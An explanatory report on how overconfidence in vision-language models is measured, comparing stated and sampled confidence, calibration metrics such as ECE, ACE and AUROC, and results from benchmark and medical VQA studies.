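# Overconfidence in vision-language models: stated confidence and sampled confidence on closed and open questions

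## Two ways to measure a model's confidence, and how to score them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a chest X-ray and the question "Is the heart enlarged?", it answers "yes" or "no"; given a photograph of a street, it may name a car or read out a shop sign. Researchers test VLMs with visual question answering (VQA), in which each item has an image, a question and a reference answer. A VLM is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, for example when only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) warn in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* that a doctor who sees 90% confidence beside a wrong diagnosis may skip laboratory tests or delay the right treatment.

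There are two common ways to measure a VLM's confidence. One is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The other is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. The two measures often disagree, and the format of the question affects both.

A closed question, such as a yes/no or multiple-choice question, has a fixed set of possible answers. An open question leaves the wording of the answer to the model. Datasets classify some questions differently. SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, counts "Which organ is abnormal, heart or lung?" as closed, while the radiology set VQA-RAD counts everything except yes/no questions as open. Byun and colleagues call only yes/no questions closed, so their open questions include some either/or questions.

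### Why one question can get several answers

A VLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text. The new token becomes part of the input for the next step. Because the draw is random, a second run can draw a different token early on, which changes the probabilities at every later step.

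A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before it converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds of "yes" to the tenth power, from 7:3 to roughly 4,800:1. Twenty runs would probably include both answers at temperature 1, but would almost certainly all give "yes" at 0.1.

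Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, use a temperature of 0.1 for the answer a user would see and 1.0 for the repeated answers from which they estimate uncertainty. They also limit each draw to the 50 most likely tokens and, among those, to the smallest set that holds 90% of the probability. On a yes/no question, a "no" with a 5% chance would therefore never appear. A confidence figure based on repeated answers thus depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so two studies with different settings do not measure quite the same thing.

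### Stated confidence

Stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The simplest prompt that Byun and colleagues use gives the model the image and the question, then adds, "Provide your answer and your confidence level (0-100%) in your answer." The reply might be "left lung, 90%".

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in many ways. The model can choose a phrase instead of a number, which researchers then convert to a number using a table. Byun and colleagues offer twelve phrases, from "almost certain" (0.95) through "about even" (0.50) to "almost certainly not" (0.05). Another variant asks for the answer first and the confidence in a separate query. A third asks for several guesses, each with its own probability, and keeps the most likely one. Researchers also have to decide how to handle a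 reply that contains no readable number. Seifi and colleagues require a fixed format and score any reply that breaks it as completely uncertain.

Stated confidence takes only one run and works on commercial models that return only text. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, add that a stated figure refers to the meaning of the answer, whatever its wording. But the model generates "90" token by token, the same way it generates "left lung", and nothing in the procedure ties that number to how often the answer is right. Byun and colleagues warn that a stated figure may mix real uncertainty with the model's habit of following instructions.

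### Sampled confidence

Sampled confidence is the share of repeated, independently generated answers that agree with the most frequent one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the image, the question, the prompt and the sampling settings the same, and run the model $N$ times, each time afresh, so that no answer can influence the next. Byun and colleagues use $N = 20$.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
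3. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and that group's share of the $N$ answers as the confidence.

In symbols, with $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ for the answers, $g(a_i)$ for the group to which answer $a_i$ belongs and $\hat{a}$ for the largest group:

$$c_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[g(a_i) = \hat{a}\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when an answer belongs to the largest group and 0 otherwise. Xiong and colleagues use a slightly different formula. They fix one answer beforehand, which need not be the most frequent one, and count how many samples agree with it.

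Sampled confidence measures how often a model repeats the same answer, so a model that mistakes the liver for the spleen in all twenty runs gets a sampled confidence of 1.0. With $N = 20$, the figure moves in steps of 0.05. It also tends to be slightly too high, because the same runs are used both to pick the most common answer and to measure how common it is. On a yes/no question, one of the two answers must appear in at least half of the runs, so the figure cannot fall below 0.5, whereas on an open question it can fall to 0.05. Comparisons between the two formats need to account for this difference.

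The second step, grouping, is trivial for closed questions because the options are the groups. For open questions, the result depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a model is asked "Which organ is abnormal?" twenty times and answers "heart" nine times, "the heart" five times, "cardiac silhouette" twice, "left lung" three times and "liver" once. Grouping by exact spelling gives a largest group of nine and a confidence of 0.45. If the answers are grouped by meaning, the first three phrases all refer to the heart, so the largest group has sixteen answers and the confidence is 0.80.

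Grouping answers by hand would take too long for thousands of questions, so researchers use a language model. Byun and colleagues show pairs of answers to a small one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and ask whether the two have the same medical meaning. Seifi and colleagues ask a different small model whether each answer entails the other, and group the two only if both entailments hold. "Left ventricle" entails "part of the heart", but the reverse is false, so a one-way test would merge a precise answer with a vague one. Ten answers can require up to ninety entailment queries, though identical answers need none.

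Errors in grouping answers directly affect sampled confidence on open questions, and closed questions have no comparable source of error. Sampled confidence is too low when the grouping model separates paraphrases and too high when it combines different answers.

### Token-based confidence

Anyone with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate its confidence directly, without asking the question repeatedly. For a yes/no question, Byun and colleagues add up the probability of every token that spells "yes" ("yes", "Yes", "YES"), do the same for "no", and divide each sum by the total of the two. If the spellings of "yes" hold 0.60 of the probability and those of "no" hold 0.20, the token-based confidence in "yes" is 0.75. This takes very little compute because it needs only one pass through the model.

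The method is less reliable when answers can be worded freely, because the model divides its probability among all the ways to say the same thing. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which both correctly answer the same question. A low probability for one phrase may therefore mean that the model is unsure of the fact, or only that it has several ways to put it. Medical answers have the same problem, as in "left ventricle" and "the left ventricular region".

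Token probabilities can also be too high. In "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong and colleagues, every token can have a high probability because each word follows naturally from the one before, but the claim is false. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, only a few of the hundreds of token probabilities belong to the answer.

One workaround, used by Seifi and colleagues, is to compute the entropy of the probabilities at each token, which measures how widely they spread, and take the mean or highest value over the answer. Others return to sampling and compute semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread across different meanings, or use self-judgement, in which the model gives the probability that its own answer is true. Byun and colleagues decide against token-based confidence as a separate measure because it would cover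 only the closed questions, a third of their set. Commercial services also often withhold the probabilities altogether.

### Who decides whether an open answer is right

Every measure of overconfidence requires accuracy as well as confidence. On a closed question, a program can check the model's answer against the key. On an open question, differences in wording are again a problem, this time between the model's answer and the reference. If the reference is "none" and the model writes "no disease", a program that compares strings marks a correct answer wrong. Researchers therefore use a language model as a judge, which receives the question, the reference and the answer and outputs yes or no.

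A judge that wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts makes a model look more overconfident than it is. Byun and colleagues checked their judge against a human expert on 125 answers. The expert accepted 77 and the judge accepted 64, wrongly rejecting 19 and wrongly accepting 6. These numbers overstate the judge's usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included all 55 cases on which three candidate judges had disagreed. On the full set of 500 answers from which the 125 came, their judge agreed with the much larger GPT-5 in 92.2% of cases.

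Byun and colleagues regard a strict judge as the safer choice because it avoids giving models credit they have not earned. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but when the judge marks right answers wrong, it lowers the measured accuracy without changing the confidence, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is. Only open questions go through the judge, so this bias would also widen the difference between open and closed questions. The sample has so many disputed cases that it is hard to tell by how much.

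### Ten questions, scored four ways

An invented example illustrates the four measures in common use. A VLM answers ten questions and gets six right. Each question has a stated confidence and a sampled confidence from ten runs. For simplicity, the answer given with the stated confidence is also the most frequent answer in the runs. In practice the two answers can differ, and each method then has its own accuracy.

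| | Six right answers | Four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.9 on each | 0.9 on each |
| Sampled confidence | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |

The **overconfidence gap** is mean confidence minus accuracy on the same questions. Stated confidence averages 0.90 and accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 0.30. The ten sampled figures add up to 7.9, so their mean is 0.79 and the gap is 0.19. A negative gap would mean that the model was underconfident.

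**Expected calibration error (ECE).** Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. A gap of zero does not guarantee this, since overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. ECE prevents the cancellation. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, with more weight for fuller bins. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, write it as

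$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{avgConf}(B_m)\,\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins (ten in their study) and $B_m$ the set of answers in bin $m$.

All the stated figures fall into a single bin, so ECE equals the gap, 0.30. The sampled figures are split into two bins at 0.75. The upper bin holds six answers with a mean confidence of 0.917. Five are right, so the accuracy is 0.833 and the distance is 0.083. The lower bin holds four answers with a mean confidence of 0.60. One is right, so the accuracy is 0.25 and the distance is 0.35. Weighting each distance by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of $0.6 \times 0.083 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.19$.

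This ECE equals the gap because both bins are overconfident. Finer bins can change that. With ten bins that include their upper edge, each distinct confidence value gets its own bin, and the single answer at 0.8 is in a bin with an accuracy of 1.0. That bin is underconfident, so ECE rises to 0.23 although the model has not changed. With few questions, ECE depends noticeably on the number of bins.

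**Adaptive calibration error (ACE)** uses the same formula but puts an equal number of answers in each bin. Byun and colleagues prefer it for overconfident models, whose confidence values cluster near 1.0 and leave most equal-width bins almost empty. In the example, the five answers with the highest sampled confidence average 0.94, and four are correct. The five with the lowest average 0.64, and two are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.14 and 0.24, and ACE is their average, 0.19.

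Papers use different names for the same metric. Kadavath and colleagues report an "ECE" with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, which Byun and colleagues call ACE.

ACE has its own weakness, because its value can depend on how ties are split between bins. The stated figures are all 0.9, so nothing determines which five answers go into which bin. ACE is 0.30 if each bin gets three right answers, but 0.40 if one bin gets five of the six.

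**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. With stated confidence, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5. With sampled confidence, each right answer at 1.0 is above all four wrong ones and scores 4, each at 0.9 scores 3.5, the one at 0.8 scores 3, and the one at 0.6 scores 1.5. The total is 19.5, so AUROC is 19.5/24, or 0.81.

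Calibration and ranking are separate properties, and a model can have either without the other. If every stated 0.9 were replaced with 0.6, the gap and ECE would both fall to zero, but the figures would still be useless for telling which four answers are wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Just Ask for Calibration* with a system that guesses at random between two answers and always reports 50%, which gives it a perfect ECE. Halving all the sampled figures, by contrast, preserves their order, so AUROC stays at 0.81, but the gap moves from 0.19 to about −0.20 and the model now looks underconfident.

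Which property matters depends on the use. If a clinic wants to send a radiologist the tenth of its scans that the model is least confident about, the scores need to rank the scans well, but they can all be too high. A doctor who weighs an 80% confidence against the risk of a biopsy needs the model to be right about 80% of the time when it gives that number.

Some papers also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is sensitive to both properties, and lower is better. In the example, stated confidence scores 0.33 and sampled confidence scores 0.21. A constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, so sampled confidence is better by this measure even though it is overconfident.

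### Where the methods come from

Both methods come from research on text-only language models. The experiments described in this part are historical background. They used models that are several generations old, and none involved an image.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began with token-based confidence on closed questions. They gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and a few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. The results depended heavily on the format. The model had to see the options before it chose, and replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

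Most of those models had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage used for most chatbots that rewards the answers people prefer. Tian and colleagues suspected that this stage makes a model's probabilities less reliable, because it trains the model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right. They compared two versions of the open model Llama-2-70B and found that the chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's.

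They then tested whether asking a model for its confidence works better, in effect an early comparison of stated and sampled confidence on open questions. To measure sampled confidence, they drew ten answers, used a language model to group equivalent ones and returned the most common. To measure stated confidence, they asked for a guess and a probability. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 with sampled confidence and 0.068 with stated confidence, while GPT-4's was 0.078 and 0.024. But Claude 1 did worse with stated confidence on a set of science exam questions (0.265 against 0.216), and ChatGPT was badly calibrated either way on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions (0.451 sampled, 0.389 stated). Asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one lowered its ECE on the science questions from 0.234 to 0.065.

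Xiong and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in the same year, including arithmetic, law and ethics, and reached a less favorable view of stated confidence. The models mostly gave confidence figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and their accuracy was well below that. They suggest that the models may imitate how people talk about confidence. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference from Tian and colleagues, who tested only short factual recall and list that as a limitation.

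Byun and colleagues trace sampled confidence to a 1993 work by Radford Neal on Monte Carlo methods, which estimate probabilities from repeated random draws, and to two later papers on language models. Wang and colleagues (2022) drew several chains of reasoning for one problem and looked for the answer they agreed on. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) added the step of grouping answers by meaning, without which counting doesn't work for open answers.

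Xiong and colleagues also tried combining stated and sampled confidence. One of their formulas weights each repeated answer by the confidence the model states for it. For example, if the model answers "Paris" twice at 90% and "Lyon" once at 60%, the combined confidence in "Paris" is 180/240, or 0.75, whereas a plain count gives 0.67. Better prompts could improve calibration, cutting ECE considerably, but they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Repeated sampling improved that separation. No method was best in every case. In one comparison, methods with access to the model's internals reached an AUROC of 0.605, against 0.522 for those without. Xiong and colleagues describe this gap as narrow, and 0.522 is barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

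## Stated confidence across ten commercial and open models

Most VLMs state high confidence even when they are wrong, as did the text-only models that Xiong and colleagues tested. A few VLMs are clearly better than the rest.

### An early test on photographs from Japan

*Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) is an early test of stated confidence in VLMs, run in December 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, both now long out of date. The test set, Japanese Uncertain Scenes, has 39 private photographs that neither model could have seen in training. Three photographs have two questions each, for a total of 42 questions. Nearly all are open, such as where someone took a photo, what dish it shows or how many people are in it. Each prompt asks for an answer followed by a confidence between 0% and 100%. Seven questions ask for a count that is practically impossible,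 such as the number of bamboo trees in a grove, and the ideal reply to these is no answer and 0% confidence.

GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision had similar accuracy, at 51.2% and 50.0%, but their mean stated confidence was 62.6% and 88.4%. In a photo of five octopuses, GPT-4V counted one and Gemini Pro Vision counted two, both with 100% confidence. When asked to count a large flock of birds, GPT-4V gave no number and stated 0% confidence, while Gemini Pro Vision answered "100" with 80% confidence. Such refusals improve GPT-4V's calibration score, because a non-answer at 0% confidence counts as perfectly calibrated.

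The study also introduced the net calibration error (NCE), which is ECE without the absolute value:

$$\text{NCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right)$$

A negative NCE means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence. Because NCE keeps the sign of each bin's distance, it equals mean accuracy minus mean confidence regardless of the binning, which is the overconfidence gap with its sign reversed. NCE was −0.113 for GPT-4V and −0.384 for Gemini Pro Vision. ECE had the same magnitude for each model, so neither was underconfident in any bin.

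The sign of the NCE matters because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also asked the text model GPT-4 to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its ECE was 0.135, close to GPT-4V's on the photographs, but its NCE was +0.135 because it was right on 92% of the sentences and stated only 78.5% confidence on average.

With 42 questions and one run per model, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Gemini Pro Vision's 38-point gap is well outside that margin, but GPT-4V's 11-point gap could be due to chance.

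For six counting questions, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked for a 95% confidence interval instead of a percentage. A well-calibrated model's intervals would contain the true count about 19 times out of 20. The paper prints ten of these intervals, five from each model, and none contains the true count. For a display of 201 pieces of sushi, GPT-4V gave 155 to 159. For the five octopuses, both models gave a zero-width interval, "1 to 1".

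The wording of the prompt also changed the result. GPT-4V gave an interval of 12 to 22 for a photo of 23 lamps. When asked for a mean and standard deviation instead, it gave 24 and 3, which puts the correct count within one standard deviation of the mean. Six questions are too few to measure how often this happens, and the study presents the counting test as a proof of concept.

On its text-only math word problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both stated an average confidence of 99.8%. GPT-4 solved 93% of them and had an ECE of 0.072, while GPT-3.5 solved 25% and had an ECE of 0.748. The entire difference in ECE came from accuracy, which is useful to remember when reading the ECE figures that follow. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ask whether GPT-4 is really better calibrated or simply right more often.

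### Ten models on larger benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2025. Its main comparison covers ten models in three groups:

- Five instruction-tuned models, which developers train mainly to follow requests: GPT-4.1, InternVL3 78B, Kimi-VL Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 72B. The numbers give the parameters in billions.
- Three text reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer: o1, Skywork-R1V2 38B and Kimi-VL Thinking.
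- Two visual reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which can also use images within the chain of reasoning.

GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and o4-mini are commercial models from OpenAI, and the other six are open. The appendix adds further models, including GPT-5.

The MMMU-Pro benchmark has questions about images from many academic subjects, here with ten answer options each. MathVista and MathVision test mathematics with diagrams. VideoMMMU tests what a model can learn from a video, and each model received 32 frames per video. Visual SimpleQA, the main source of open questions, tests short factual answers about an image.

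The prompt told the model to reason step by step and then give its answer and a confidence between 0% and 100% in marked fields. If a reply broke the format, GPT-4.1 tidied it up. Xuan and colleagues dropped the replies that contained no confidence figure, fewer than 2% of the total. They then computed ECE with ten bins. These are the results for five of the models on two benchmarks:

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
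|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

More accurate models tend to have a lower ECE here, so, as with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy has to be separated from confidence. ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap, so a model's mean confidence can't be higher than its accuracy plus its ECE. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals that sum. Xuan and colleagues find overconfidence across a wide range of confidence levels, so the sum is probably close to mean confidence for most models.

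For GPT-4.1 the sum is 97% on both MMMU-Pro and MathVision, although its accuracy is 22 points lower on MathVision, so its confidence barely changed on the harder questions. For o3 the sum falls from 78% on MMMU-Pro to 67% on MathVision, so its stated confidence must have been much lower than GPT-4.1's on both benchmarks.

On the hardest part of VideoMMMU, GPT-4.1 and o3 were about equally accurate (40.8% and 41.7%), so accuracy can't explain the difference between their ECEs of 0.549 and 0.092. GPT-4.1 probably stated about 96% confidence on average, and o3 at most 51%.

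The most overconfident result in the study is from an older open model, Qwen2-VL 7B, on MathVision. It was right 18.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.793, which suggests an average stated confidence near 98%.

Some models' confidence is not even useful for ranking answers. On MathVision, AUROC was 0.822 for o3, 0.674 for GPT-4.1 and 0.510 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, barely above chance.

The MathVista results warrant more caution. Accuracy ranges only from 40.0% for Qwen2-VL 7B to 51.6% for GPT-5, while the same two models score 18.3% and 65.5% on MathVision. Even o3 has an ECE of 0.242 and an AUROC of 0.586 on MathVista. Errors in the reference answers or the marking could explain these results, because they would lower every model's measured accuracy and make correct, confident answers look overconfident. Xuan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

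The ECE of a model's stated confidence varies little between runs, but it can depend on whether the prompt asks for confidence in numbers or in words. Across three runs on MMMU-Pro, o3's ECE was 0.047, 0.042 and 0.059, and GPT-4.1's stayed between 0.321 and 0.325. Asking for words instead of numbers raised ECE from 0.174 to 0.275 for o4-mini, lowered it from 0.312 to 0.232 for Skywork-R1V2, and made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

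### The same content as an image and as text

Overconfidence on an image question could come from the image or from the question itself. To separate these two causes, Xuan and colleagues used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents each problem both as an image and as text. For example, a model might have to decide whether a function is even or odd from either its graph or its formula. It might also have to find the best move in a chess game from either a picture of the board or a list of the moves so far. For problems about networks, the text version is a table of which points are connected.

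Most models were worse calibrated on the images:

| Model | Accuracy, image | Accuracy, text | ECE, image | ECE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.5% | 89.7% | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 78.1% | 88.8% | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 69.0% | 87.2% | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 85.9% | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.7% | 67.3% | 0.467 | 0.284 |

Adding accuracy and ECE again suggests why. For GPT-4.1, the sum is 99% on text and 97% on images, so its confidence probably fell by about 2 points on images while its accuracy fell by almost 11. The older Qwen2-VL 7B also fits this explanation. It was more accurate on images than on text (49.2% against 44.2%), and its ECE was lower on images (0.389 against 0.470).

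The other exception is o3, whose ECE was also lower on images, partly because it was underconfident on text. It solved 99.3% of the mathematics problems in text form, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.007 of its 0.075 ECE there, and the rest must be underconfidence.

o3's overall ECE of 0.037 on images also understates its calibration error in three of the four subject areas. Its ECE was 0.088 for mathematics, 0.162 for games, 0.094 for science and 0.034 for algorithms. The overall figure is so low because pooling the subjects lets overconfidence in one cancel underconfidence in another when the answers share a bin.

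In a second experiment, Xuan and colleagues tested fifteen models on a version of MMMU-Pro in which the image contains the full text of the question, so the model has to read it before answering. All fifteen were less accurate and worse calibrated on this version. ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.077 for o3, from 0.321 to 0.373 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.387 to 0.496 for InternVL3. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.5%, while its mean confidence probably stayed at 97%.

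The results from Visual SimpleQA are more mixed. It also has a text-only version, and nine of fourteen models had a higher ECE with the image than without it. The other five, including GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, had a lower ECE with the image. So extra overconfidence on images is common in these models, but some of the stronger ones avoid it on some tasks.

### Whether reasoning with images improves calibration

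Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images, as o3 and o4-mini do, improves calibration. In their main comparison, these two models have the lowest ECE on every benchmark. On VideoMMMU and MathVista, o3 is better calibrated than models of similar accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't explain its advantage.

But the claim is based on only two models, both from OpenAI. OpenAI has not published how it trained them, and they may differ from the other eight in many ways besides reasoning with images, such as being trained on different data or rewarded for accurate confidence figures. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the two models' results or check whether the pattern holds for other developers' models.

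The two models also differ a lot. On MMMU-Pro, o4-mini's ECE of 0.174 is closer to the 0.245 of o1, which is in the text reasoning group, than to o3's 0.047. If reasoning with images were the main cause, o3 and o4-mini would probably be more alike.

The results on IsoBench's chess problems fit the claim even less well. When the models received the game as a list of moves, without an image, o3 had an ECE of 0.106 and o1 had 0.425. With a picture of the board, the figures were 0.162 and 0.522. The difference between the two models is almost as large without an image as with one, which suggests that o3 is more cautious in general and that its handling of images contributes little to the difference.

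Newer models from the same company aren't always better calibrated. GPT-5, which came out after o3, was more accurate than o3 on MMMU-Pro (76.6% against 73.7%) and MathVision (65.5% against 56.0%), but its ECE was higher on both, at 0.109 and 0.161. On Visual SimpleQA, its ECE was lower than o3's (0.054 against 0.085).

The evidence that reasoning in text improves calibration is also weaker than it first appears. Kimi-VL has an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version, which allow a closer comparison than models from different families. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version had an ECE of 0.433 and the instruction-tuned version 0.492. But the reasoning version was also 6.5 points more accurate, and accuracy plus ECE comes to 88% for both, so reasoning seems to have made Kimi-VL right more often without lowering its confidence. On Visual SimpleQA, the reasoning version was worse calibrated,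 with an ECE of 0.476 against 0.421.

A direct test would be to train one copy of an open model to reason with images and another to reason only in text, then compare their confidence at equal accuracy. Without a test like this, the safest reading is that o3 stated much better confidence figures than its contemporaries, for reasons only OpenAI can know.

### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models have replaced all those above, and most of the figures for their successors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, some with images, in multiple-choice or short-answer form. Each model states its confidence along with its answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported calibration errors above 70% for every model they tested at the exam's launch.

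That figure is a root-mean-square error, not an ECE, and comes from Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety. It is calculated by squaring the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Large distances count for more, and the result is at least as high as an ECE computed from the same bins.

The choice of questions also raises the error. Phan and colleagues tested every proposed question on leading models and kept only those the models got wrong. Many of those wrong answers were presumably confident. The same models would look less overconfident on an ordinary set of questions.

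A wiki article on the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

The best models have improved since the launch but are still far from calibrated. Mean confidence again can't exceed the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which is 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, 81% for GPT-5 Pro and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest calibration error although it answered 11 points fewer questions correctly than Gemini, so its low error must come at least partly from lower stated confidence. Accuracy had risen further by mid-2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. At that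 accuracy, the overconfidence gap can't exceed 44.5 points, which is the gap for a model that always states 100% confidence.

Errors in the answer key may inflate measured overconfidence, because a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident when the key is wrong. According to the same wiki article, the research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly confirmed this.

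A model with a low calibration error can still make many mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that is always wrong but has a calibration error of zero because it always states 0% confidence.

None of the multimodal models in the February results has a separate score for image questions. The article lists a text-only score only for models that can't take images, such as gpt-oss-120b. We therefore can't tell from these results whether Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are more overconfident on image questions than on text questions.

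*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested some of the same models on easier questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5%. Nearly all the models did well on mathematics. On questions whose answer nobody could know, they tended to state 25% confidence, the lowest option, even when they guessed right more than 25% of the time. The breakdown doesn't separate images from text, so it doesn't provide the comparison missing from Humanity's Last Exam.

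Recent studies that do focus on images use much smaller open models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tests models of about 2 billion parameters on degraded images, and *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) uses the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to study how stated confidence relates to the reasoning that precedes it.

*VL-Calibration* (2026), which also works with small Qwen3-VL models, reports a manual review of 1,000 answers that sorted the wrong ones with a confidence above 0.40 by cause. The most common cause was that the model had misread the image or described something that wasn't there. In some other cases, it had relied on what is usually true instead of on the image. If larger models fail in the same way, that would help explain why GPT-4.1 was almost as sure of its answers on images as on text. A model that has misread a graph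 can still reason correctly from the misreading, and that reasoning would give it no cause to lower its confidence.

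## Stated and sampled confidence compared on the same medical questions

The results so far come from stated confidence alone. Byun and colleagues measured stated and sampled confidence on the same 2,012 questions about medical scans, 670 of them closed (yes/no) and 1,342 open. They tested eight open-weight models: three sizes of Qwen3-VL (2B, 8B and 32B), three of InternVL3 (2B, 8B and 38B) and two of LLaVA-NeXT (7B and 34B). They conclude that sampled confidence is better calibrated overall. Their results clearly support this for open questions, but on closed questions each method is better calibrated for four of the eight models.

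### Six ways to ask for a figure

Byun and colleagues tried six prompts for stated confidence. Each includes the image and the question.

- The plain prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100% in the same reply.
- The reasoning prompt asks the model to think step by step and write out its reasoning before the answer and the confidence.
- The penalty prompt is the plain one with a warning that the model will face punishment for a wrong answer given with high confidence.
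- The top-three prompt asks for three guesses with probabilities that add up to 100%.
- The two-step method asks for the confidence in a separate prompt, after the model has answered.
- The phrase prompt asks for one of the twelve phrases instead of a number.

The basic prompt for sampled confidence tells the model to give only the answer. A second version asks for reasoning before each of the twenty answers.

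The prompts can change the answers as well as the confidence, and the most common of twenty answers may be right more often than a single answer. The comparison below has no accuracy figures for the stated-confidence prompts, so a lower calibration error could come from better answers, better confidence figures or both.

### The plain prompt against basic sampling

These are the calibration errors (ACE) for the plain prompt and basic sampling, with the lower figure of each pair in bold:

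| Model | Closed, sampled | Closed, stated | Open, sampled | Open, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.224 | **0.199** | **0.345** | 0.411 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.214 | **0.180** | 0.400 | **0.363** |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.212 | **0.166** | 0.349 | **0.321** |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.194 | **0.192** | **0.249** | 0.421 |
| InternVL3-8B | **0.152** | 0.176 | **0.228** | 0.352 |
| InternVL3-38B | **0.122** | 0.164 | **0.294** | 0.406 |
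| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | **0.165** | 0.371 | **0.256** | 0.539 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | **0.212** | 0.241 | **0.360** | 0.551 |
| Mean | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.310 | 0.421 |

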